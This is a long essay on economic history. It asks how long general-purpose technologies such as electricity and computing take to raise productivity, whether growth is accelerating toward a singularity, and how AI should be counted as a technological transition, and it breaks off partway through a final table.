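In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Two years later David compared computers with the dynamo, which suggested that Solow's remark was premature. David and Wright report that computers and related office machines supplied at most 1.5 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979. The share rose to 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent by 1990. They judge that the American economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as American factories were electrified in 1900, some two decades before the productivity surge of the 1920s.

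Growth sped up in the second half of the 1990s. The figures below come from Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, whose work Crafts used for comparison with steam. They show how many percentage points a year each factor contributed to growth in output per hour in American business outside farming.

| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and communications | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
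| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

By these estimates, computing accounts for the whole acceleration, because the contribution of everything else hardly changed. But Oliner and Sichel did not separate out the effects of those years' economic boom, and any indirect benefits of computing would be counted in the second row.

The first column casts doubt on Solow's paradox. Computing was already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth when Solow could not see its effect, more than steam ever added in Britain. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) also found that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995, and Crafts later wondered whether the real paradox was that people had expected so much. Solow was right that overall growth was poor, but it might have been poorer still without computers.

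David and Wright blame part of the delay on the kinds of computers firms bought. In the 1970s, many offices used machines built only for word processing. Cheaper and more flexible personal computers replaced them in the 1980s and let people produce better-looking documents and more elaborate reports. But they did little to change how groups worked together, and large companies often used them only as terminals for an old mainframe. Factory owners had done something similar with group drive, when they attached new motors to old shafts. Measured output also left out some of the benefits of computers, such as the better service an airline provided by taking telephone bookings at any hour.

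The surge lasted about ten years. American productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, although firms kept buying computers and software. We cannot tell from productivity figures alone whether this slowdown marked the end of the transition or a pause before further gains. If it was the end, computing took about 35 years from the microprocessor of 1971, the same as electricity by Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates. If it was a pause, the transition has already lasted more than 50 years.

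### Why the gains come late

A new technology usually pays off only with complementary investment in new skills, buildings, processes and organisation. This investment may cost more than the machine itself. A factory owner could buy an electric motor in a day, but getting the full benefit required a new building, a new way of organising work, and workers used to both.

Old equipment slows adoption further, even when everybody agrees the new kind is better. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs 100 a year to run, while an electrified one would cost 80, plus 30 a year to pay for its construction. A firm with no factory must pay for a building either way, so it would choose electricity. A firm that already owns the steam factory compares 100 with 110 and keeps what it has. It will switch when the old plant wears out, or when electricity becomes cheap enough to justify scrapping a factory that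 still works. Industrial buildings last for decades, so this alone can account for much of the delay.

Learning also takes time. Managers can find out which arrangements work only after somebody has tried them. Workers need a suitable education too. David and Wright argue that American employers wanted literate people who could keep adapting to new routines, and that the growing number of high-school graduates supplied them. In Britain, apprenticeship was declining and no equivalent schooling had replaced it, which may be one reason British factories gained less from the same motors.

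This investment can distort productivity statistics. Statisticians count the hours that employees spend redesigning a business, but mostly do not count the redesigned business as something the firm has produced. Measured productivity first dips and later rises above where it began, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth 1 unit a year. It buys a new technology and assigns ten workers to spend five years reorganising the business around it. Their work creates procedures and knowledge worth 50 units, which then bring in an extra 10 units a year, or 20 per cent of their value.

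| Years | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Output that statisticians count | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 6 onwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity is 10 per cent lower for the first five years, although the firm is producing as much as ever, because it keeps a tenth of its output for its own future use. From year 6 measured productivity is 10 per cent higher than at the start. That increase overstates the technology's benefit, because the extra 10 units a year are a return on the 50 units the firm gave up, and the firm only breaks even at the end of year 10. If statisticians could see the hidden investment and count it as capital, they would find no change in total factor productivity in any year.

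A useful technology would add a real gain to this. Across a whole economy, the dip would probably look like slow growth rather than a fall, since most firms would not be reorganising at the same time.

The J-curve plausibly explains part of what happened with electricity and computing, but it is easy to misuse. Hidden investment is hard to measure, so almost any disappointing decade could be either the bottom of a J or a decade in which the technology was not much use. David and Wright warned that the history of the dynamo was a fair reason not to give up on computers yet, but did not prove that a productivity surge had to follow. Other causes of electricity's slow years are also well documented, including expensive power and a world war.

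### How quickly countries begin to use a technology

Other economists have measured a similar-sounding quantity, the adoption lag: the time between a technology's invention and its first adoption in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years.

Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred each country's adoption date from the shape of later growth. Use of a technology normally rises steeply at first and then more gently. If a country's use is still climbing steeply when the records begin, the technology probably arrived there recently. Their 2008 draft uses the example of steam and motor ships, which it dates from a 1788 patent. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and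 1959 for Nigeria, or 25 to 171 years after the patent.

The method works only where the data are good enough. About a third of the estimates in the draft were unusable, many because they implied that a country adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The average lag in the draft was 47 years, higher than the median of 35 because a few lags were very long.

Countries adopt newer technologies sooner after they are invented. Comin and Hobijn found that for every decade later a technology was invented, the adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so digital technology and recent globalisation cannot fully explain it. Comin and Hobijn add that it cannot continue forever, and at that rate an average lag of 45 years would reach zero for technologies invented about a century later.

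*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extended the approach to 25 technologies in 139 countries and distinguished when a technology arrives from how intensively people then use it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added mobile networks and green energy, for a total of 31 technologies, again in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, based on the 57 per cent of cases with usable estimates.

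| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have fallen, but the newest figures exaggerate the fall. The 4G data end in 2023, so the longest lag they can include is 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that adopt 4G later. 4G also improved existing mobile networks, while electricity needed new power stations and wires. The lags also depend on which invention date is used. Fink and colleagues date electric vehicles from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but people were driving electric cars before the First World War, and an earlier date would make the lag far longer. Solar power and electric vehicles are already exceptions to the trend,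 perhaps because both depend on expensive equipment and supporting infrastructure.

None of these numbers measures how long a leading economy takes to reorganise. Adoption lags measure when countries first take up a technology, averaged over rich and poor countries alike. The similarity between a 45-year lag and the estimate of about 40 years for a transition is a coincidence. Fink and colleagues date electricity from 1882, when New York's large central power station was running. The United States therefore had almost no lag, yet productivity in its factories did not surge until the 1920s. A country can also adopt a technology and use it very little. On average, developing economies use the technologies in the WIPO study about half as intensively as advanced ones.

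### When transitions overlap

The histories of electricity and computing suggest that a leading economy takes roughly 30 to 50 years to adjust to a transformative technology after it arrives. Steam took longer by most estimates. Two transitions overlap if the second technology arrives before the economy has finished adjusting to the first.

By Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates, electricity arrived in 1894 and information technology 77 years later, in 1971. Even a 50-year transition to electricity would have ended 27 years before information technology arrived. Perez's five revolutions began closer together, with gaps of 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. None would have overlapped if each took 30 years, but if each took 50, the revolution of 1829 would have overlapped with the revolution of 1875 for four years, and the revolution of 1875 with the revolution of 1908 for 17 years.

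In the next table, hypothetical technologies arrive at regular intervals, the first in the year a person is born. The table shows how many transitions start and finish within an 80-year life, and how many are under way at once, on average, if the pattern continues.

| Years between arrivals | Completed, if each takes 30 years | Under way at once | Completed, if each takes 50 years | Under way at once |
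|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A person who lives to 80 will see the end of a 50-year transition only if it begins by the time they are 30, and a transition that long cannot fit inside a 45-year working life. If transitions are faster, a person sees more of them finish, but fewer are under way at once. If new transformative technologies arrive more often, both numbers rise.

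The table assumes that transitions do not interfere with each other, but history suggests that they do. Steam was still spreading through British industry when electricity arrived, growing from about 2 million horsepower in 1870 to nearly 10 million in 1907. In Japan, electricity cut short the spread of steam. David and Wright describe how electric motors reached Japanese weaving while many small workshops still used hand looms. Steam engines had been too expensive for these workshops, but small motors were affordable, so they went straight from hand power to electricity.

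## Has major change been speeding up over the long run of history?

The world economy grows far faster today than it did a thousand years ago, so in that sense change has sped up. It is much less certain that this acceleration has followed a steady curve that can be extended into the future. If the gaps between major changes keep shrinking, several will eventually fall within one lifetime, however few fell within past lifetimes. People who expect this rely on lists of historical milestones and estimates of past world output.

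### Lists of milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the first argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. A singularity here is a point at which change becomes so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. Kurzweil collected lists of turning points from various scholars and found that the gaps between events shrank exponentially towards the present. But three years earlier Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had fitted curves to 13 similar lists and preferred an S-shaped curve, on which the pace of change has already peaked.

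The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the tidiest series of turning points in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He takes 2040 as the end point, measures the time before it in 80-year lifetimes, and finds that each turning point is half as far from 2040 as the one before.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
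| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Farming and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, European printing, the Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment and the first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, modern chemistry |
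| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers and spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote |

In this series, someone born in 1720 who lived to 80 would have seen no turning points after their birth year. Someone born in 1960 would see four after theirs by age 75 (in 2000, 2020, 2030 and 2035) and, in principle, infinitely many by 80.

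The dates are less precise than they look. Schmidhuber allows an error of not much more than 10 per cent, but he lists the Reformation under 1400 and elsewhere in the same paper dates it to about 1516. That is 524 years before 2040 instead of 640, an error of 18 per cent. Most entries also combine several events, and some important event could be found for almost any date. For 2020, one person might choose large language models and another the Covid-19 pandemic, and both will probably get a chapter in the history books.

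The end date also depends on the choice of events. In 1947 François Meyer identified upswings in human development in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Each gap between these upswings is about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing around 2180, well over a century later than in Schmidhuber's series.

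Schmidhuber himself raises the most damaging objection, that people remember recent events in more detail. He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on European printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so this historian could have extended the pattern and predicted that the gaps would shrink to zero in about 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies may devote equal amounts of memory to successive periods that are each half as long as the one before.

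A made-up history shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose one notable event happened every ten years for the past 5,120 years. A historian writes nine chapters about it and picks one event for each. The most recent chapter covers the period from 10 to 20 years ago, the next covers 20 to 40 years ago, and so on, doubling in length each time. The most recent chapter has only one event to pick from, while the earliest has 256. The chosen events get closer together toward the present, much as they do in Schmidhuber's table, even though the rate of events never changed.

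Schmidhuber also notes that the historians Kurzweil relied on are all modern, so they probably share the bias. He admits to a personal motive, because he was born in 1963, would like to witness the convergence, and does not expect to live long past 2040. A list of milestones would look much the same whether or not change had accelerated, so it is poor evidence for either acceleration or a constant pace.

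### Hanson's growth modes

Estimates of output avoid this difficulty, because nobody has to decide which events were important. The economist Robin Hanson used them to describe two million years of history as a short series of "growth modes", during which world output doubles at regular intervals. For most of that period he had to infer output from population, reasonably assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision of Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*.

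| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output in this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His preferred model has the economy approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, because it treats the switch from farming to industry as a long process in which the new mode outweighs the old one only in 2020. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he used rounder doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, which make the two speed-ups about 250-fold and 60-fold.

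Hanson's forecast assumes that the next mode will differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. He divides 6.3 years by each past speed-up, including one from the growth of animal brains before humans, and gets a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000), the doubling time is "measured in days, not years". The magazine article gives a range of a week to a month, which does not quite follow from its own figures, since 15 years divided by 250 and by 60 is about three weeks and three months. The range fits the earlier model's 6.3 years better.

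The forecast also depends on the form of the model. Hanson tried a simpler version that just adds four growth modes together, and it fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. In this version the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. In the one test of prediction he reports, he used only the data up to 1900 to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The simpler model came closer, predicting a factor of 35 when the true figure was 37, while his preferred model, which gave the two-week doubling time, predicted a factor of 22.

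Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of the economy as foraging or farming did, the next mode of growth should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of making the comparison put it between 2067 and 2120. In the magazine article, he suggested a date of around 2075.

### An economy that doubles every month

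Hanson's extrapolation doesn't depend on any particular technology, but his candidate is the whole brain emulation, or "em". Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, then run a working model of it on a computer. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth perhaps a few thousand. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he gives three reasons why ems would make the economy grow much faster. Firms could make a skilled worker far more quickly than parents and schools can raise one. The cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And as the economy grew, more people and ems would work on improving computers, which would make workers even cheaper.

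Hanson thinks that if this transition were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Within two more years it might have grown a millionfold.

Hanson described the resulting society in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where he suggests that the era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. His earlier figures give a similar estimate. By his count, past eras (including the growth of animal brains) lasted 7 to 16 doublings. If ems doubled the economy every month and their era lasted for as many doublings, it would be over in 7 to 16 months. A person who was 30 when it began would see two changes of growth regime before turning 35, first from industry to ems and then from ems to whatever followed.

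Hanson's scenario is the clearest example of several changes of growth regime within one lifetime, and it holds even if change is much slower than in his main account. A reader's comment on his blog post *Testing My Growth Model* quotes an earlier paper in which he calculated that machine intelligence would cut the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. At that rate, 7 to 16 doublings would take about 10 to 24 years, still well within a lifetime. The argument also doesn't require emulated brains. AI has so far advanced by training neural networks on data, but Hanson says any machines that can do most important mental work as well as people would be enough.

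The second change is much harder to defend than the first, because Hanson explains what might follow industry but has only the pattern of past accelerations to suggest what might follow ems. In the 2000 revision, he says it is unclear how many faster growth modes are possible, and that the economy would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades. If it reached them during the age of ems, growth would slow at the end of that age, and people alive at the time would have seen only one acceleration.

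### Roodman's single curve

David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to explain the same history with one curve. Without its random element, Roodman's model is short:

growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B

Here s is a constant. The growth rate stays the same if B is zero and rises as the economy gets larger if B is above zero, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Roodman puts B at 0.55, based on estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 68 per cent as long.

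World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. By this rule, the next four doublings would take 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and infinitely many doublings would occur before about 2060. In Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks and uses the whole series instead of just the latest doubling, output becomes infinite even sooner, with a median year of 2047.

Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse because it has destroyed something it depends on. He does not believe output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics.

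In the theory behind the curve, a larger population has more inventors, and everybody benefits because ideas can be shared. If one farmer copies another's better plough, both can use the design. For most of history, better technology also fed more people, who produced more ideas. Roodman argues that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth, because it appears in standard economic models only when economists assume it. Yet output per person in the United States has grown fairly steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7 per cent a year.

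An older forecast of this type dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 per cent a year. So a curve can fit 2,000 years of estimates and still fail within one lifetime. The world economy has not obviously been accelerating lately either. Hanson, who takes the prospect of future acceleration seriously, found that it grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003.

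Hanson and Roodman describe the past differently, but their forecasts are closer than they seem. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that Hanson extrapolated only one step. If each new growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last and gives way to the next after a similar number of doublings, new modes soon arrive within days of each other, and then within seconds. A series of separate jumps therefore also ends in a singularity, unless something stops it.

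### How much do we know about early growth?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence for hyperbolic growth before the twentieth century. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he saw almost no sign that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth would explain the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth would.

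His main complaint is about the data. The best-known statistical case for hyperbolic growth is a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, and its population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examines the usual source of such figures, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). Most of the atlas's figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave 35 per cent of countries the same growth rate between the years 1 and 1000. They also defended their world population total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it better fitted an exponentially rising curve.

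This is a problem for both models. The output series that Hanson used takes most of its farming-era population figures from this atlas, by way of Kremer. Guinnane thinks McEvedy and Jones wanted their figures to show a constant rate of growth until the late Middle Ages. The steady doubling every 900 years that Hanson found under farming may therefore partly reflect what McEvedy and Jones expected in the 1970s. The economist Angus Maddison, whose output estimates are the standard ones for the past two thousand years, also relied heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500.

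A calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in reply to Garfinkel, shows how much the evidence for acceleration can depend on one guess, the population in the year 1. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the ten thousand years of farming before the year 1. Starting from the 4 million people that Hanson assumes, this gives an absurd 52 billion at the time of the Roman Empire, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a 100-fold increase, to 400 million people. That is high but not absurd, and most of the evidence for acceleration within the farming era disappears.

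Christiano accepts that these early figures are too uncertain to settle much. He still thinks a single accelerating curve is more likely at the outset, because it has fewer adjustable numbers than a model with three separate modes. He adds that growth since 1500, the period with the best figures, rose gradually and did not jump from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries would also look gradual. He finds it easy to believe in a real break, because farming societies got their energy from plants and muscle, had few educated people and did almost no organised research.

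Radiocarbon dating offers an independent check, because archaeologists can estimate how population changed by counting the dated remains from each period. In many regions the counts rise in isolated bursts, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. This pattern looks more like a set of local jumps than one smooth curve. But Garfinkel himself gives about a one-in-three chance that these data cannot help decide between the two views, and Christiano trusts them even less.

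Roodman fairly objects to Garfinkel's definition of the hypothesis. Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), but any B above zero is enough to produce a singularity. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 but includes zero and values not far below Roodman's 0.55. Roodman concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes. When he fits his model to the data up to 1700, it gives only about a 10 per cent chance of output in 1820 being as high as it actually was.

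Neither side has shown that the other is wrong, and the early figures are so poor that it is hard to see how either could. Garfinkel concludes only that growth accelerated greatly at least once in recent centuries and that what happened before then is mostly unknown. That is the safer basis for a forecast because it claims less.

### The Industrial Revolution took several lifetimes

Most economic historians now accept that growth accelerated gradually during the Industrial Revolution, which historians once described as a sudden take-off in Britain in the late eighteenth century. In 1982 the economic historian Knick Harley argued that earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton and iron, which were growing unusually fast. His figures imply that British income per person grew by only 0.33 per cent a year from 1770 to 1815, and by 0.86 per cent a year from 1815 to 1841. Income takes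 210 years to double at the first rate and about 80 years, a whole lifetime, at the second. Nicholas Crafts, whose work on steam also found a late effect, came to much the same view as Harley.

In 2013 prices, British output per person was about £1,900 in 1750, £2,300 in 1800 and nearly £5,000 in 1900. It is now more than £30,000. Most of the increase since 1750 came after 1945, nearly two centuries after the first cotton mills. Someone born in 1750 who lived for 50 years saw average output rise by about a fifth, less than many people today would expect in twenty years.

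Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that these averages hide rapid change in particular regions, in the work of women and children, and in industries that left few records. A Lancashire hand weaver could lose a livelihood within a few years while national income barely changed. Such upheaval in people's lives is a good reason to call the period revolutionary, but the change of growth regime, which Hanson and Roodman try to project, was slow.

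According to Hanson, the change to farming took a few millennia, or dozens of lifetimes, while the change to industry took a few centuries. He stresses that each change took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. By that rule, the next one should take less than 15 years. But nobody has yet lived through an entire change of growth regime.

### Why two changes cannot establish a trend

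There is reasonable evidence for only two changes of growth regime, farming and industry. That gives us one gap between changes, and we would need at least two to know whether the gaps are shrinking. Hanson gets extra cases by including the growth of animal brains and, more tentatively, of the universe, but he admits that an increase in brain size is not obviously an increase in economic output.

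Hanson has only two speed-ups to compare, of about 250-fold and 60-fold. That is too few to predict whether the next would be 200-fold, 15-fold or wouldn't happen, and the 250-fold figure depends on an estimate of foraging populations that could be badly wrong. Roodman's curve uses dozens of data points, but many of the early ones are guesses that draw on one another, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent estimates would.

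A more modest argument remains, made in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*. Growth has sped up enormously over history, and economists do not fully understand why, or why it has been roughly constant since 1900, so it would be overconfident to rule out another acceleration. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is a law of nature, but it supports only some chance of one more change of growth regime. The case for two within a lifetime requires reasons to think the first would quickly cause the second.

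## Is AI one transition, several, or a continuation of computing?

There are four main ways to count AI. It could be a late stage of information technology, or a new general-purpose technology. It could be a new way of inventing things, which would make other technologies arrive sooner. Or it could be a series of technologies, in which language models, software agents, robots and automated research each bring their own transition.

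How AI is classified greatly changes the number of transitions one person sees. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival of information technology to 1971, before someone born in 1990 could see it. If AI is part of information technology, that person could live to 80 without seeing any technology on the narrow list arrive. If AI is a new technology, they will see one arrive, and if it is a series of four, they could see four.

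### A late stage of computing

Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions, the latest being the age of information, and does not think AI has started a sixth. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she argues that no single technology can drive decades of growth, which requires a cluster of technologies. She places AI in an existing cluster because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. She calls AI, robotics and internet-connected devices a possible third chapter of the revolution that began in 1971.

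Perez mainly compares AI to plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production, chemical firms began to make nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber on an industrial scale. These materials spread to every industry, made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. Perez still regards them as part of the mass-production revolution. She likewise places electricity within the age of steel, because it needed cheap steel for its equipment and cables.

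Her answer settles little, as the example of electricity shows. Electricity is one of only three technologies on the narrow list, so someone could accept her whole argument and still expect AI to change work as much as electricity did. Depending on an older technology is also weak evidence of being part of it. Computers depend on electricity, but few people would call them a late stage of electrification.

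Economists have a different version of this view, based on productivity figures. Baily, Byrne and colleagues say generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other material, may prove no more important than earlier advances in information technology, whose benefits are already part of the productivity trend (*Generative AI at the Crossroads*, 2025, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting). In the journal version (*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, 2026), they add that the gains from older kinds of machine learning may be fading. Generative AI would then have to match those gains just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

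Suppose productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year, with older digital technology contributing 0.5 percentage points. If that contribution disappears while generative AI adds 0.5 points, growth stays at 1.5 per cent, although without AI it would have fallen to 1 per cent. Steady growth would therefore fit the view that AI continues the digital revolution, but it would not show that AI was useless.

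Baily and colleagues raise this as a risk to their forecast, but don't think it is the most likely outcome. They conclude that generative AI is probably both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. Their confidence varies a little, since they call the evidence "substantial" in the conference paper and "suggestive" in the abstract of the journal version.

### One new general-purpose technology

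Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, treats AI as a possible successor to steam, electricity and information technology. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a distinct general-purpose technology, because it makes new kinds of goods and services possible in many fields. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says AI already meets all the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology.

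Several researchers have tested this claim with data. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, looked at American patents from 1990 to 2019. They checked whether AI patents were growing in number, whether inventors in many fields cited them, and whether they combined AI with many other technologies. To measure the spread of citations, they used this formula:

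generality = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of citations from each field

If the citations come equally from four fields, each field's share is 0.25 and the score is 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. If 90 per cent come from one field and 10 per cent from another, the score is 0.18.

Deciding which patents were about AI was difficult, so Hötte and colleagues compared four methods, which identified between 67,187 patents (using keywords) and 595,047 (using the US patent office's machine-learning method). Only about 10,000 patents were identified by all four methods, or 1.36 per cent of the 735,565 identified by at least one. Yet AI had all three traits whichever method they used, which makes the result more convincing. Two of the methods showed faster growth in recent years, while the other two showed a slowdown. Other recent candidates for general-purpose technologies had similar results, so the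 test does little to distinguish AI from the rest of the digital economy.

*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) compared 21 emerging technologies using job postings from 2010 to 2019 on more than 40,000 online job boards. It used job postings because firms often hire people to work on a technology before they patent anything. A technology ranked high if many industries advertised for people who knew it, many of those jobs were in research, and the research jobs were also spread across industries.

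Machine learning ranked at or near the top, along with big data, data mining, data science, business intelligence and language processing. Goldfarb and colleagues treat these six as a single candidate general-purpose technology, since one such technology can include several that work together. They stress that the ranking is only relative, because there is no agreed minimum score for a general-purpose technology.

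For counting transitions, which technologies this group includes matters more than how high it ranks. Firms were using data mining and business intelligence long before chatbots, so a group that contains them looks as much like a stage of computing as like something new. An earlier study of research papers, *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018), has the same limitation. It found that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had grown fast and made an impact in new fields, but computing did that too. All three studies use data from before ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022.

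How much firms have to reorganise would be better evidence. Baily and colleagues point out that firms that were digital from the start adopted earlier AI systems most readily, because they had less to change. If generative AI also benefits mainly these firms, it will look like a continuation of computing. If other firms have to reorganise to benefit from it, as factories did with electric motors, it will look more like a new general-purpose technology.

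### A new method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) suggested in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that AI might be a general-purpose "method of invention". Baily and colleagues compare such methods to the microscope, which helps researchers keep making discoveries. The microscope's effect on growth can therefore last much longer than the light bulb's.

On this view, AI is itself a general-purpose technology and also makes later ones arrive sooner. Suppose they would otherwise arrive every 40 years. If AI doubled the pace, an 80-year life would contain four of them instead of two.

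Baily and colleagues give examples of how generative AI can help at several stages of research. It can sharpen a blurred picture of a distant galaxy, simulate industrial processes and help draft grant applications. Their broader evidence is weaker. An index of American AI patents rose by half after 2018 but has stayed at about that level since 2019, and it measures research on AI, not research done with AI. Since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research or invention on conference calls, which may only reflect investors' interest in it. Data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, are more direct. Relative to their numbers, scientists use it almost as heavily as people in computing jobs do, though this does not prove that discoveries are coming faster.

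AI may not be unusual in being a method of invention, either. Kishtainy says that industrial revolutions bring new methods of invention, and that the first brought ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. Anyone arguing that AI is different would need to show that inventions are arriving faster per researcher in fields far from computing, such as medicine or materials.

### A series of technologies

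The case for counting AI as a series of transitions is the least developed of the four. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that AI can prepare, carry out and check economic tasks itself, as well as make workers more productive. This suggests that agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision, differ in kind from chatbots, which answer questions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) suggests that AI may be an underlying method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. But these technologies could together bring just one transition.

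Baily and colleagues would count most of the series as one technology. They class agents, and the software that connects AI models to robots, as follow-on inventions from generative AI. They even class ChatGPT this way, because it made an existing kind of model easier to use. On their account, a robot that runs on a language model is to AI roughly what the washing machine is to electricity. The broad list, however, offers a precedent for counting such inventions separately, since it lists the railway and the iron steamship apart from the steam engine.

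AI may also be one of several technologies that happen to be arriving together. In *The Exponential Age* (2021), Azeem Azhar names four areas that are advancing at once: computing, energy, biology and manufacturing. He says that in each, the performance a given sum buys is growing by more than 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, the same sum buys 2.6 times as much after ten years and nearly 11 times as much after 25. Azhar compares this with the arrival of the car, the telephone and electricity, which helped to turn his part of London from fields into a suburb in about 25 years.

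If Azhar is right, a person could live through several transitions even if AI brings only one of them. But rapid improvement doesn't make a technology general-purpose. Goldfarb and colleagues included 3D printing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR in their comparison, and judged that most technologies outside the machine-learning group were unlikely to become general-purpose in their current form. They did not test renewable energy. Azhar's later article *AI is the third general purpose technology in a century* uses a simpler count, listing AI after electricity and computing and leaving out energy and biology.

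The next table shows what each way of counting AI would add to the narrow list, and what evidence would favour it.

| AI is | Arrivals added | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| A late stage of computing | None | Productivity keeps to its old trend, and AI pays off mainly in firms that are already digital |
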